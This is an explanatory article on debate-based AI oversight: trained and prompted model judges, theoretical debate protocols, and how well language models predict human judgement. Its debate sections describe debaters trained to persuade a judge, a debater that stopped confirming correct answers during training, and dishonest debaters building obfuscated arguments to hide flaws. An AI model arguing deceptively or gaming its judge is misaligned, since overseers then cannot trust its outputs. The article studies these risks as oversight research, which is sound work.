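The trained judge then supplied the rewards for debaters built on Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. A verdict comes only at the end of a debate, so the researchers needed a way to credit each speech. At each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Two turns produced four complete debates. Suppose the judge's confidence in this debater was 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that began with opening 1, and 0.5 and 0.4 in the two that began with opening 2. The openings then score 0.70 and 0.45, and training pushes the debater to prefer opening 1 with probability:

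1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.70 − 0.45))) ≈ 0.85

The 7 is a setting for how much a difference in the judge's confidence counts. Debaters trained this way beat debaters that learned only which of the two speeches had scored higher, so the size of the judge's confidence mattered, and so did its calibration.

In each of the two iterations of this training, the judge model scored four debates for each side of 1,252 questions, or about 20,000 debates in total. People had supplied 1,611 verdicts, all for earlier studies, so there were about twelve model verdicts for every human one.

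Training the debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although nobody rewarded them for its accuracy. Training advisers to persuade brought no such gain. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% of the time after hearing one adviser. When it read speeches from two opposing advisers who couldn't see each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. Most of the benefit seems to have come from hearing both sides, and little from rebuttal. The judge's verdicts were equally accurate when each debater gave only one speech and couldn't reply.

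This design assumes that people's verdicts on one set of debaters predict their verdicts on another. The judge had trained on arguments by people and GPT-4-Turbo, but not on any transcripts from the Llama debaters it was rewarding. At first it sided with the new advisers only 36% of the time, a possible sign of distribution shift. Arnesen and colleagues suspected that either unfamiliar text or weaker arguments explained this.

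To test whether the debaters had learned only to persuade this judge, the researchers showed their debates to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, without training it on the human verdicts. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, which would help almost any judge. But GPT-4o is also a language model, so its agreement is only weak evidence that people would have picked the same winners. The debaters also had an advantage because they had read the story. A judge that can weigh quotations may do less well against debaters who reason better than it does.

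### Judges that work from a prompt

The newest designs use no human verdicts on the task. Kenton and colleagues had one model play both debaters, Alice and Bob, and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to judge whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debating model started slightly weaker than the judge and soon became stronger.

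The researchers' main reason for using a model judge is that people can't judge attempts at long tasks quickly enough. A single attempt can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In the plan Kenton and colleagues describe, people no longer judge individual debates, but they design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

The formula still gives Bob 1 − p(τ), so he gets a higher reward whenever Alice loses, even if her answer is right. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he stopped doing so during training and ended up behaving the same as under a prompt that told him to attack. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob's role is to make sure a flawed answer loses. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible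 whatever the facts.

In maths, the judge model doesn't have to match human judgement, because an answer key can show whether it is right. It does have to on tasks that depend on taste or values, where its idea of a good answer replaces a person's. Kenton and colleagues suggest checking results on such tasks with a stronger model that is kept out of the training. This would reveal some of the weaker judge's errors, but the stronger model would then have to match human judgement too.

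A prompted judge also has to make good use of what the debaters say. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any models. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge labelled the solution right or wrong. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the labels were clearly better with a critic than in consultancy, where the judge heard only the proposer's defence. In the other two pairings, adding a critic made no difference.

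The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge checked far less often with a critic than without one, and reported the critic's objection as an opinion. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

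In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This improvement is valuable for a reward signal because approving a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it. But the test compares judges' verdicts with correct answers, and people may respond to a critic quite differently from model judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly failed to help weaker models, which suggests that people do respond differently.

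### Debaters who predict people

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had the debaters use the model of human judgement and kept real people for the judging. They wanted to fix a weakness in the 2018 theory, which allowed debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to defend the truth. In *doubly-efficient debate*, an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however long the disputed computation is.

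The theory represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions as a person would. Both the debaters and the judge can query it. In practice, the judge's queries go to a human rater, while a debater predicts what a person would say, based on its original training and on earlier debates. Only the judge's queries take human time, so debaters can rely on thousands of predicted judgements.

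In the simplest protocol, as in the debate over a circuit of logic gates, Bob points to one step of Alice's work and the judge checks only that step. Here the steps include each human judgement that Alice has predicted. If Alice has drafted a long contract, for example, raters need to read only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

People often disagree with one another, so a second protocol makes Alice predict a proportion. Suppose she is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has been told to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She drops one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so raters are asked whether they see one. Alice wins if about three-quarters of them do, and Bob wins if only half do. Alice is judged on how well she predicted the raters' answers, so she can win even if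 most of them are wrong about the study.

The number of raters depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If every probability in the oracle shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and Alice loses the disputed step if her estimate differs from the raters' by 1/(4d) or more. To measure their proportion that precisely, the judge collects this many answers:

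192 × d² × log 100

For K = 1, Alice has to be within 1/600, and the formula requires about 20 million answers to a single question. This number is fixed, as the theorem guarantees, but it is far more than the million judgements that human models were meant to save. A practical version would have to accept a rougher check. With 100 raters, a measured proportion of 75% has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, which is small enough to catch Alice if people are evenly split but not if 70% agree with her.

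K can also be large. In the worst case it grows in proportion to T, the number of steps in the work, because tiny errors at every step can add up to a large one at the end. The protocol saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T, so for a task of 10,000 steps, K would have to be well below 100.

Doubly-efficient debate assumes a closer match between model and person than any of the other designs. Its theorems require debaters to simulate human judgement very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this may overestimate AI systems, and leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. Real people can correct a bad prediction, but only if Bob notices it and objects. If both debaters misjudge people in the same way, which is likely when they are copies of one model, neither objects and the error goes uncorrected. After training,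 no rater takes part, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### How few consultations are enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) study how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. They call the minimum for a yes-or-no question f its *debate query complexity*, or DQC(f), and prove that it grows only logarithmically with the input's length for every problem in PSPACE, the class that the 2018 theory had reached.

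If every bit of the input matters, the number of bits the judge reads must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the input's length. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^q different positions. To be able to reach any of n input bits, the judge must therefore read at least log₂(n) bits, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random saves at most a few bits.

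These figures are counts of bits read, while doubly-efficient debate counts judgements by people. A bit may record a logic gate's output, which can be checked without judgement. In the proof, Alice also writes out the judge's decision procedure step by step so that Bob can point to a mistake. Nobody can write out a person's decision procedure like this, and a language model's is too opaque for the debaters to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges and questions about human values as open problems.

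*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for dealing with *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater quickly builds an argument so tangled that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Her opponent, Bob, either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to individual claims, in which case she loses, or picks one claim to examine further. They repeat this for a set number of levels, and then a person judges the one small claim that remains.

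Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support the assumption. If she had said that 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol doesn't allow her to rely on such a narrow margin.

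Li and colleagues measure this fragility with ρ, which is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and higher when she claims fewer. Bob's chance of following a lie through all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d, so the debate has to run roughly ρ^d times to catch it reliably. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 64 runs, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the question. Covering every claim in the tree would take 99³ checks, or about 970,000.

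Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, because finding the flawed claim takes on the order of ρ^d queries. Every earlier theory of debate treats human judgement that way. Protocols that need fewer queries for these problems would have to use some structure in how people judge, such as a regular relation between their answers to similar questions.

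## How models of people are built and how closely they match

A human model can work only if people's judgements follow patterns that a machine can learn. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from models of people in psychology experiments, opinion surveys and online discussions, rather than from work on debate and amplification. Researchers build these models in four main ways.

| Method | What the model receives | What training rewards | Typical failure |
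|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | A short description of a person or group | No training | Answers vary too little |
| Life story or interview | A long first-person account | No further training | An invented story fits a type of person, not an individual |
| Fine-tuning (further training) on records | Past situations and what people did in them | Giving the recorded choice or words a high probability | The model learns habits and style instead of reasons |
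| Reinforcement learning | A situation and a profile of the person | Responses that score as similar to the real one | The result is only as good as the scoring |

### What counts as a match

A model can match people in one respect and fail badly in another. Suppose 100 people rate, from 1 to 5, how much a city's transit plan should take account of costs thirty years away. Forty answer 1, ten answer 2, ten answer 4 and forty answer 5. A model that always answers 3 would match the average rating but nobody's actual rating.

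To measure the match between two spreads of answers, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use the total variation distance, or TVD. This is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one spread into the other. If P is the people's spread, Q the model's, and U an even spread over all the options, then:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Score = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

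A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even spread scores 0. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by an average over the whole data set, because the formula fails when people are evenly spread. Three imaginary models of the 100 people show how much the measures can differ.

| Model | Average answer | Score for spread | Chance of matching a given person |
|---|---|---|---|
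| Answers 3 in 80% of cases, 2 in 10% and 4 in 10% | 3.0 | −100 | 2% |
| Gives each answer as often as people do, but at random | 3.0 | 100 | 34% |
| Always answers 1 | 1.0 | −50 | 40% |

The first model has exactly the right average but a poor spread, and 80 of its 100 answers would have to change to match the population, compared with 40 for an even spread. If the human predictor H' behaved like this, X would mostly learn a compromise that none of the 100 people chose. The second model reproduces the population perfectly but contains no information about any individual in it. The third is the best guess about an individual for a model that can't distinguish between people, but it describes the population badly.

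A debate verdict has only two options, so the share of people who pick Alice determines both the average and the spread. A 60% share could mean that six people in ten always pick her, or that everyone picks her six times in ten. Asking the same people again would show which is true. This matters because repeating the question averages out a person's wavering, but if people consistently disagree with each other, the designers have to decide whose judgement counts.

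A retest also shows how well any model of an individual could be expected to do. If a person gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a model that matches 68% of the person's answers does 85% as well as the person, so the 68% alone understates how good the model is.

For a training signal, the outcome matters most. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom to fine-tune models to write opinions on behalf of individual members of a group. Another model then turned each group's opinions into a consensus statement. They argue that copying a person's every word is too strict a standard, because much of the wording doesn't affect the result, and also too loose, because small errors can build up over the exchange. They call a stand-in good if the group reaches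 outcomes that are worth as much to its members as those they would have reached in person. By that standard, a model judge is good if debaters trained on its verdicts turn out like debaters trained on people's verdicts, though this is expensive to test.

### Describing a person in the prompt

Persona prompting needs the fewest resources of any method, since it requires neither training nor records of individuals. SimBench is its broadest group-level test. Hu and colleagues put 20 data sets into one multiple-choice format, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with participants from over 130 countries. They described each group to 45 language models and compared the predicted distribution of answers with the real one.

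The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so it closed about 40% of the gap between an even spread and the truth. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

The models were best at predicting stated opinions and worse at predicting choices, such as which gamble people would take. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories, and on how funny people find jokes, even the leading models' predictions were often less accurate than guessing that every answer was equally common. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages models from taking up views like these.

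Narrowing the description to a particular group made predictions worse. Scores fell by 1.2 points when the prompt gave the group's gender, by 5 points for its politics and by almost 10 for how religious it was. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which such groups differ most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller. But questions on which groups differ are the ones for which people would want a persona.

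### Life stories and interviews

*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) replaces the list of traits with a life story. A *base model*, which is a language model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, writes the story in the first person from an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself". The story may mention a home town or money troubles, and it also carries a tone and values. The same model then answers survey questions as a continuation of the story.

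To represent a real population, Kang has to match stories to people. The model answers demographic questions for each story, which gives a probability for each trait. The weight of a match is the product of the probabilities for the real person's traits:

w = P(trait 1) × P(trait 2) × … × P(trait k)

For a woman aged 30 to 49 with a degree, a story with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 for those three traits has a weight of 0.27, the product of the three. One version of the method then pairs people with stories to maximise the total weight. Base models given these stories matched the spread of opinion in Pew Research Center surveys more closely than those given earlier kinds of persona, including for under-represented groups. Models given longer stories, written as interviews and screened by a chat model that rejected poor passages, also reproduced the way American partisans exaggerate what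 the other side thinks of them.

Because the stories are invented, these results concern groups. To model individuals, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 real people for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). The model's answers to a long social survey matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers two weeks later did. The interviews took about 2,100 hours, or one working year, whereas a million ten-minute verdicts would take 83 working years. But the survey measured settled attitudes, and an interview about someone's life may be much less useful for predicting how they would judge an unfamiliar argument.

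### Centaur and ten million choices

Fine-tuning trains a model on records of what people did rather than descriptions of who they are. The best-known example is *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), which uses 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with the instructions first and then each choice and its result. The data set, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In many of the experiments, participants choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

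Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these texts. Training counted only the words that recorded a person's choice, so that the model would learn to predict people and not to recite instructions. It minimised the average of

−log p(choice | instructions, earlier choices and their results)

Fine-tuning increased the model's parameter count by 0.15% and took about five days on one processor. The researchers trained the model on data from 90% of the participants, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table converts their log scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the person's actual choice.

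| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. This is probably the strongest evidence that one model can predict many kinds of human choice, though critics have questioned what Centaur learned.

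One objection to Centaur is that it relies more on the participant's earlier choices than on the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still beat specialised models when they removed the task, but did worse than those models on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted everything except the sequence of keys a participant had pressed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices and beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

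Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The test with the letter J is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the text still described every round of the original task and showed that the participant had not pressed J every time. A good predictor of that participant should expect the same pattern to continue. The test that gave Centaur only the sequence of keys is stronger evidence. But Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it made some use of the information about the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, an outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought the test did not refute the general approach but had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

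A second objection is that a model can predict people's choices well and still act differently from them when it plays alone. Suppose someone choosing between two slot machines plays the first for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the second for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a player who followed it would never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on both prediction and playing alone, with advice from Binz on how to use it. In a game whose better machine changed halfway through, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama without the fine-tuning. When it played by itself, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

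In this game, Centaur had to predict the choices of a simple learning program, not a person, but a second game used human data. People explore more with six choices left than with one, and Centaur's own play didn't show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same game, but they compared total rewards and a general measure of exploration. Namazova and colleagues looked at how play changed with the number of choices left, so the two findings may both be right. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

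The third objection is that Centaur has none of a person's limits. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues gave it simple tests on which it behaved in ways no person could. It recalled up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and could be made to "respond" in one millisecond, according to O'Grady's news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025).

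Centaur's researchers did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's test. They had already softened their main claim. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, while the journal version uses the phrase only in its conclusion and makes no strong claim. Binz told O'Grady that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. His group later used Centaur as a target for improving simpler models that people can interpret, according to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026).

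Much of the dispute is about whether predicting behaviour explains it. Pirolli calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether similar behaviour shows a similar mechanism. A training signal has to keep working when debaters change their arguments, even if it doesn't explain people's judgements. A shortcut that predicted judgements of the old arguments may fail on the new ones.

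The first two objections affect debate and amplification differently. In debate, a model judge reads one finished transcript, usually without a record of the same person's earlier verdicts, so it would lack the information that helps Centaur most. In amplification, H' has to act on the results of its own earlier questions, which is closer to playing the slot machines than to predicting someone else's next move.

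### Simulated people in conversation

Fine-tuning on conversations requires a model to produce sentences as well as choices. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 2,792 Americans discussing 107 controversial topics in groups of four. These were ordinary discussions, with no judge or winner. Each participant gave an opinion on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5, wrote a short post, chatted for four minutes with each of the other three in turn, and then gave an opinion again.

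The researchers built a *digital twin* of each participant by prompting a language model to play that person, using their demographic details, opening opinion with reasons, and first post. The twins did best when they only had to write the next message in a real conversation. In that setting, messages from the best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, differed in stance from the person's by an average of 1.13 points, on a scale where neighbouring answers are one point apart. The average gap grew to 1.30 points when twins talked only to other twins.

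Chuang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the human messages. The models' messages became closer to people's in length and shared more words with them, but they were no closer in meaning or stance. This may be because fine-tuning gives every word the same weight. "I agree that fasting is good for you" and "I don't agree that fasting is good for you" differ by one word, so a model can get most of the words right while arguing for the opposite side.

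Over the discussion, opinions within the simulated groups moved closer together, both in public posts and in private ratings, while the human groups stayed as divided as they started. The twins responded to the same influences as people, but more strongly. The correlation between a participant's change of stance and the gap between their first partner's stance and their own was 0.38 for people and 0.50 for twins. The simulated groups used GPT-4o-mini with prompts alone, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have made the twins change their stances more or less.

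A panel of such models would be a poor substitute for human judges who discuss a debate before voting, because the models would tend to agree by the end of the discussion and their agreement would look like confidence.

### Rewarding the right response

Reinforcement learning can reward the meaning of a response instead of its exact words. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to respond to posts, news and emails as particular people had. The data contain 216,000 real responses by 26,000 people, including Reddit comments, book reviews and messages to chatbots. For most of the data, the model received a profile summarised from up to 20 of the person's earlier responses.

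Wu, Choi and colleagues found that a model gets too little guidance when its reward is another language model's score for how similar its response is to the real one. Suppose someone's comment showed sympathy for the victims of a fire, opposed the government's policy and was sarcastic. Three attempts that each get one of these features right could all receive the same low score, which wouldn't show which feature to keep.

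They therefore trained the model to name such features separately, as well as to write whole responses. In each training step, it described one of six aspects of the person's likely response: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or manner of communication. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared a batch of these descriptions with the real response and scored each from 0 to 1. The trained model reasons about these aspects before writing a response.

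A different scoring model, from Anthropic, rated the results. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of real responses, compared with 10.4 for a model trained on the simple similarity reward and 9.5 for Qwen3-8B before training. The models fine-tuned to imitate the words scored lowest, because they copied people's tone well but often took the opposite side.

In a separate test, 111 people wrote their own response to a Reddit post and compared it with responses from three models. HumanLM's response was closest for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for the model trained on the simple reward. The scoring model had given the model trained on the simple reward a higher score than the untrained one, but slightly fewer people chose its response as the closest. That difference is small in a group of 111, but it shows why a reward of this kind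 needs checking with people.

Even 13.2 is a low score, and scores are low partly because people vary so much. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month of trying to train on responses written by language models rather than by people. When asked to comment on a post about whether politics on social media was ruining people's lives, language models agreed or disagreed for mostly the same few reasons. Real users also mocked the post or said that ignoring politics is a privilege.

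The training reward climbed steadily with 10,000 model-written responses but barely moved when the same method was used with about 10,000 real ones. Text from GPT-4o-mini, which a different company built, was also nearly as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own text, while real responses were much less predictable. A project that trained its model of human judgement on model-written judgements could therefore see excellent progress while learning very little about people.

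### Why a better assistant can be a worse stand-in

Base models learn by predicting text that millions of people wrote. If half of those people would answer yes to a question and half no, the best prediction is 50% for each, and a model that puts 99% on yes incurs a large loss whenever the answer is no. Chat training instead rewards answers that raters like. Suppose yes gets an average reward of 0.55 and no gets 0.45. A model that always says yes then averages 0.55, while one that splits its answers evenly averages 0.50. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which weakens this effect, but training still favours giving a single answer.

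Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their chat-trained versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, chat training raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more and became a loss when the normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8. For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Debates over close questions are likely to be more evenly divided than that. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, a 2026 paper by Binz and colleagues listed in the references of *mini-psych-agent* (2026), seems from its title to report a similar finding.

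On SimBench, chat models hold all the top scores, and the best base model reached only 15.9. With the same Llama model, ordinary chat training gave a score of 16.6 and Centaur's training gave 8.5, both higher than the base version's score. These results contrast with Kang's conclusion that base models are the right starting point for simulating people and that asking an assistant to play a person is the wrong approach.

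Kang compared what models say when they speak as a person, while the chat models in SimBench only had to estimate percentages for a group. A chat model can correctly estimate that people are split 60 to 40 and still give the same answer every time it plays one of them. This suggests asking a prompted judge to estimate what share of people would side with Alice, rather than to pick a winner. For the chat models that Hu and colleagues tested, written percentages were also more accurate than the models' internal probabilities. Arnesen and colleagues found the reverse for their debate judge after training it on human verdicts, so the best way to get an estimate may depend on how the judge was trained.

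Greater ability also has mixed effects on how closely models match people. Larger models scored higher on SimBench, and across eight models the scores correlated strongly with results on a test of broad knowledge (0.94) but much less with results in competition mathematics (0.48). Extra reasoning before answering didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, and Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning is poorly suited to simulating quick human judgements.

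Knowing more about people makes them easier to predict, but a model also has to ignore what it knows and they don't. Centaur's 256 digits are an extreme example of failing to do this, and the model in *Judge AI* that applied precedent more accurately than real judges is a milder one. If a debater's argument contains a subtle error that 70% of people would miss, a capable model will notice it and may rule against the debater every time. Those rulings would mispredict most human verdicts, and this mistake becomes more likely as models improve.

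## Model judges and human judges watching the same debates

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys, games and conversations that nobody had to judge. Two studies compared people and language models as judges of debates, one using the same claims and the other using the same transcripts. Both studies prompted all their model judges rather than training them on human verdicts.

### Debates about COVID-19

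*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Scientific articles settle whether each claim is true. The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing both reliable and unreliable websites, and the judge could question them after each round.

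In 448 debates, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both sceptics and people with mainstream views gained about seven points. In 448 consultancy sessions, where people heard a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views did worse after these sessions, while the sceptics did somewhat better.

The researchers then used models as judges. They gave some of the models a persona copied from a real participant, including the participant's age, education, politics and answers to questions about COVID-19.

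| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues see the persona judges' high scores as a promising sign for supervising advanced AI. But these judges were inaccurate imitations, because they scored seven or eight points higher than the people they were copying. A faithful copy of someone who is right 70% of the time should also be right about 70% of the time.

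The researchers also counted how often a model and a person reached the same verdict on the same claim. After a debate, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. After consultancy, adding a persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. The judges asked their own questions, so the model and the person read different transcripts, which probably lowered all four figures.

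### How much agreement accuracy produces

Two judges who are both usually right will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, then on a question with two possible answers:

Expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If two judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of cases (0.49 + 0.09). Agreement rises to 100% if they make the same mistakes and falls to 40% if they never make a mistake on the same case. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one judge can predict the other.

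*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared people with image classifiers, corrects for this using a standard statistic, Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the judges' errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that the judges always agree. Correcting for chance matters more as accuracy rises. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another study of vision, points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases even if their errors are independent.

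Applying the formula to the COVID-19 debates gives the following results. The last row is an imaginary judge with the answer key.

| Judge | Accuracy | Expected agreement with people | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% | 58% | 67.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 77–79% | 61% | 66.1% | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| A judge that is always right | 100% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 0 |

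The hypothetical judge agrees with people more often than either model judge does, even though it predicts none of their mistakes. Adding a persona made GPT-4o more accurate but, if anything, lowered its agreement (κ) with the people it was imitating. With 448 debates, each κ has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the drop could be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that personas made the judges more realistic after a debate.

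This matters because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy on those questions, so the main reason to trust the verdicts of a learned model of human judgement is that people would have given the same ones.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific developments, such as operational quantum computers and "mirror" molecules, which reverse the shape of those found in nature. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three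 short turns each. People and models could then read the same stored transcripts.

The 507 people were split across five experiments, and each judged a single debate or consultancy. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 who answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer, and four changed a right answer to a wrong one. The group started below 50%, probably because the researchers had made the false statements plausible. Among 80 people who heard a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

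The model judges started from a very different position.

| Judge, with no assigned belief | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

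Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and most of these facts were probably in the models' training data. If so, the result reflects what the models already know more than how they respond to arguments. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to use a model in place of a human judge, because a judge that already knows the answer can't show how a debate would affect someone who doesn't.

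### Judges with false beliefs

To get model judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues gave each model judge a general belief in its prompt, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They sorted the human judges by their existing beliefs. The table shows how often each group chose the right statement before and after a debate.

| Judge | With a true belief | With a false belief | Gap in points |
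|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 42 → 26 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 72 → 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 → 80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 93 → 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 → 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 70 → 94 |

Debate brought the two groups of people closer together, mostly by correcting those who had started with a false belief. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither change is statistically significant on its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were the judges, the two groups moved further apart, and judges with a false belief were wrong even more often after reading arguments for both sides.

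Despite these differences, the averages across both groups were close, at 60.9% for GPT-4o and 57.6% for people. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o judges were either nearly always right or usually wrong, while people fell in between. The models' general beliefs also matched their answers to the specific question more often, 87% of the time compared with 67% for people. A mismatch can occur when, for example, someone doubts that supersonic airliners ever flew but remembers that Congress argued about them.

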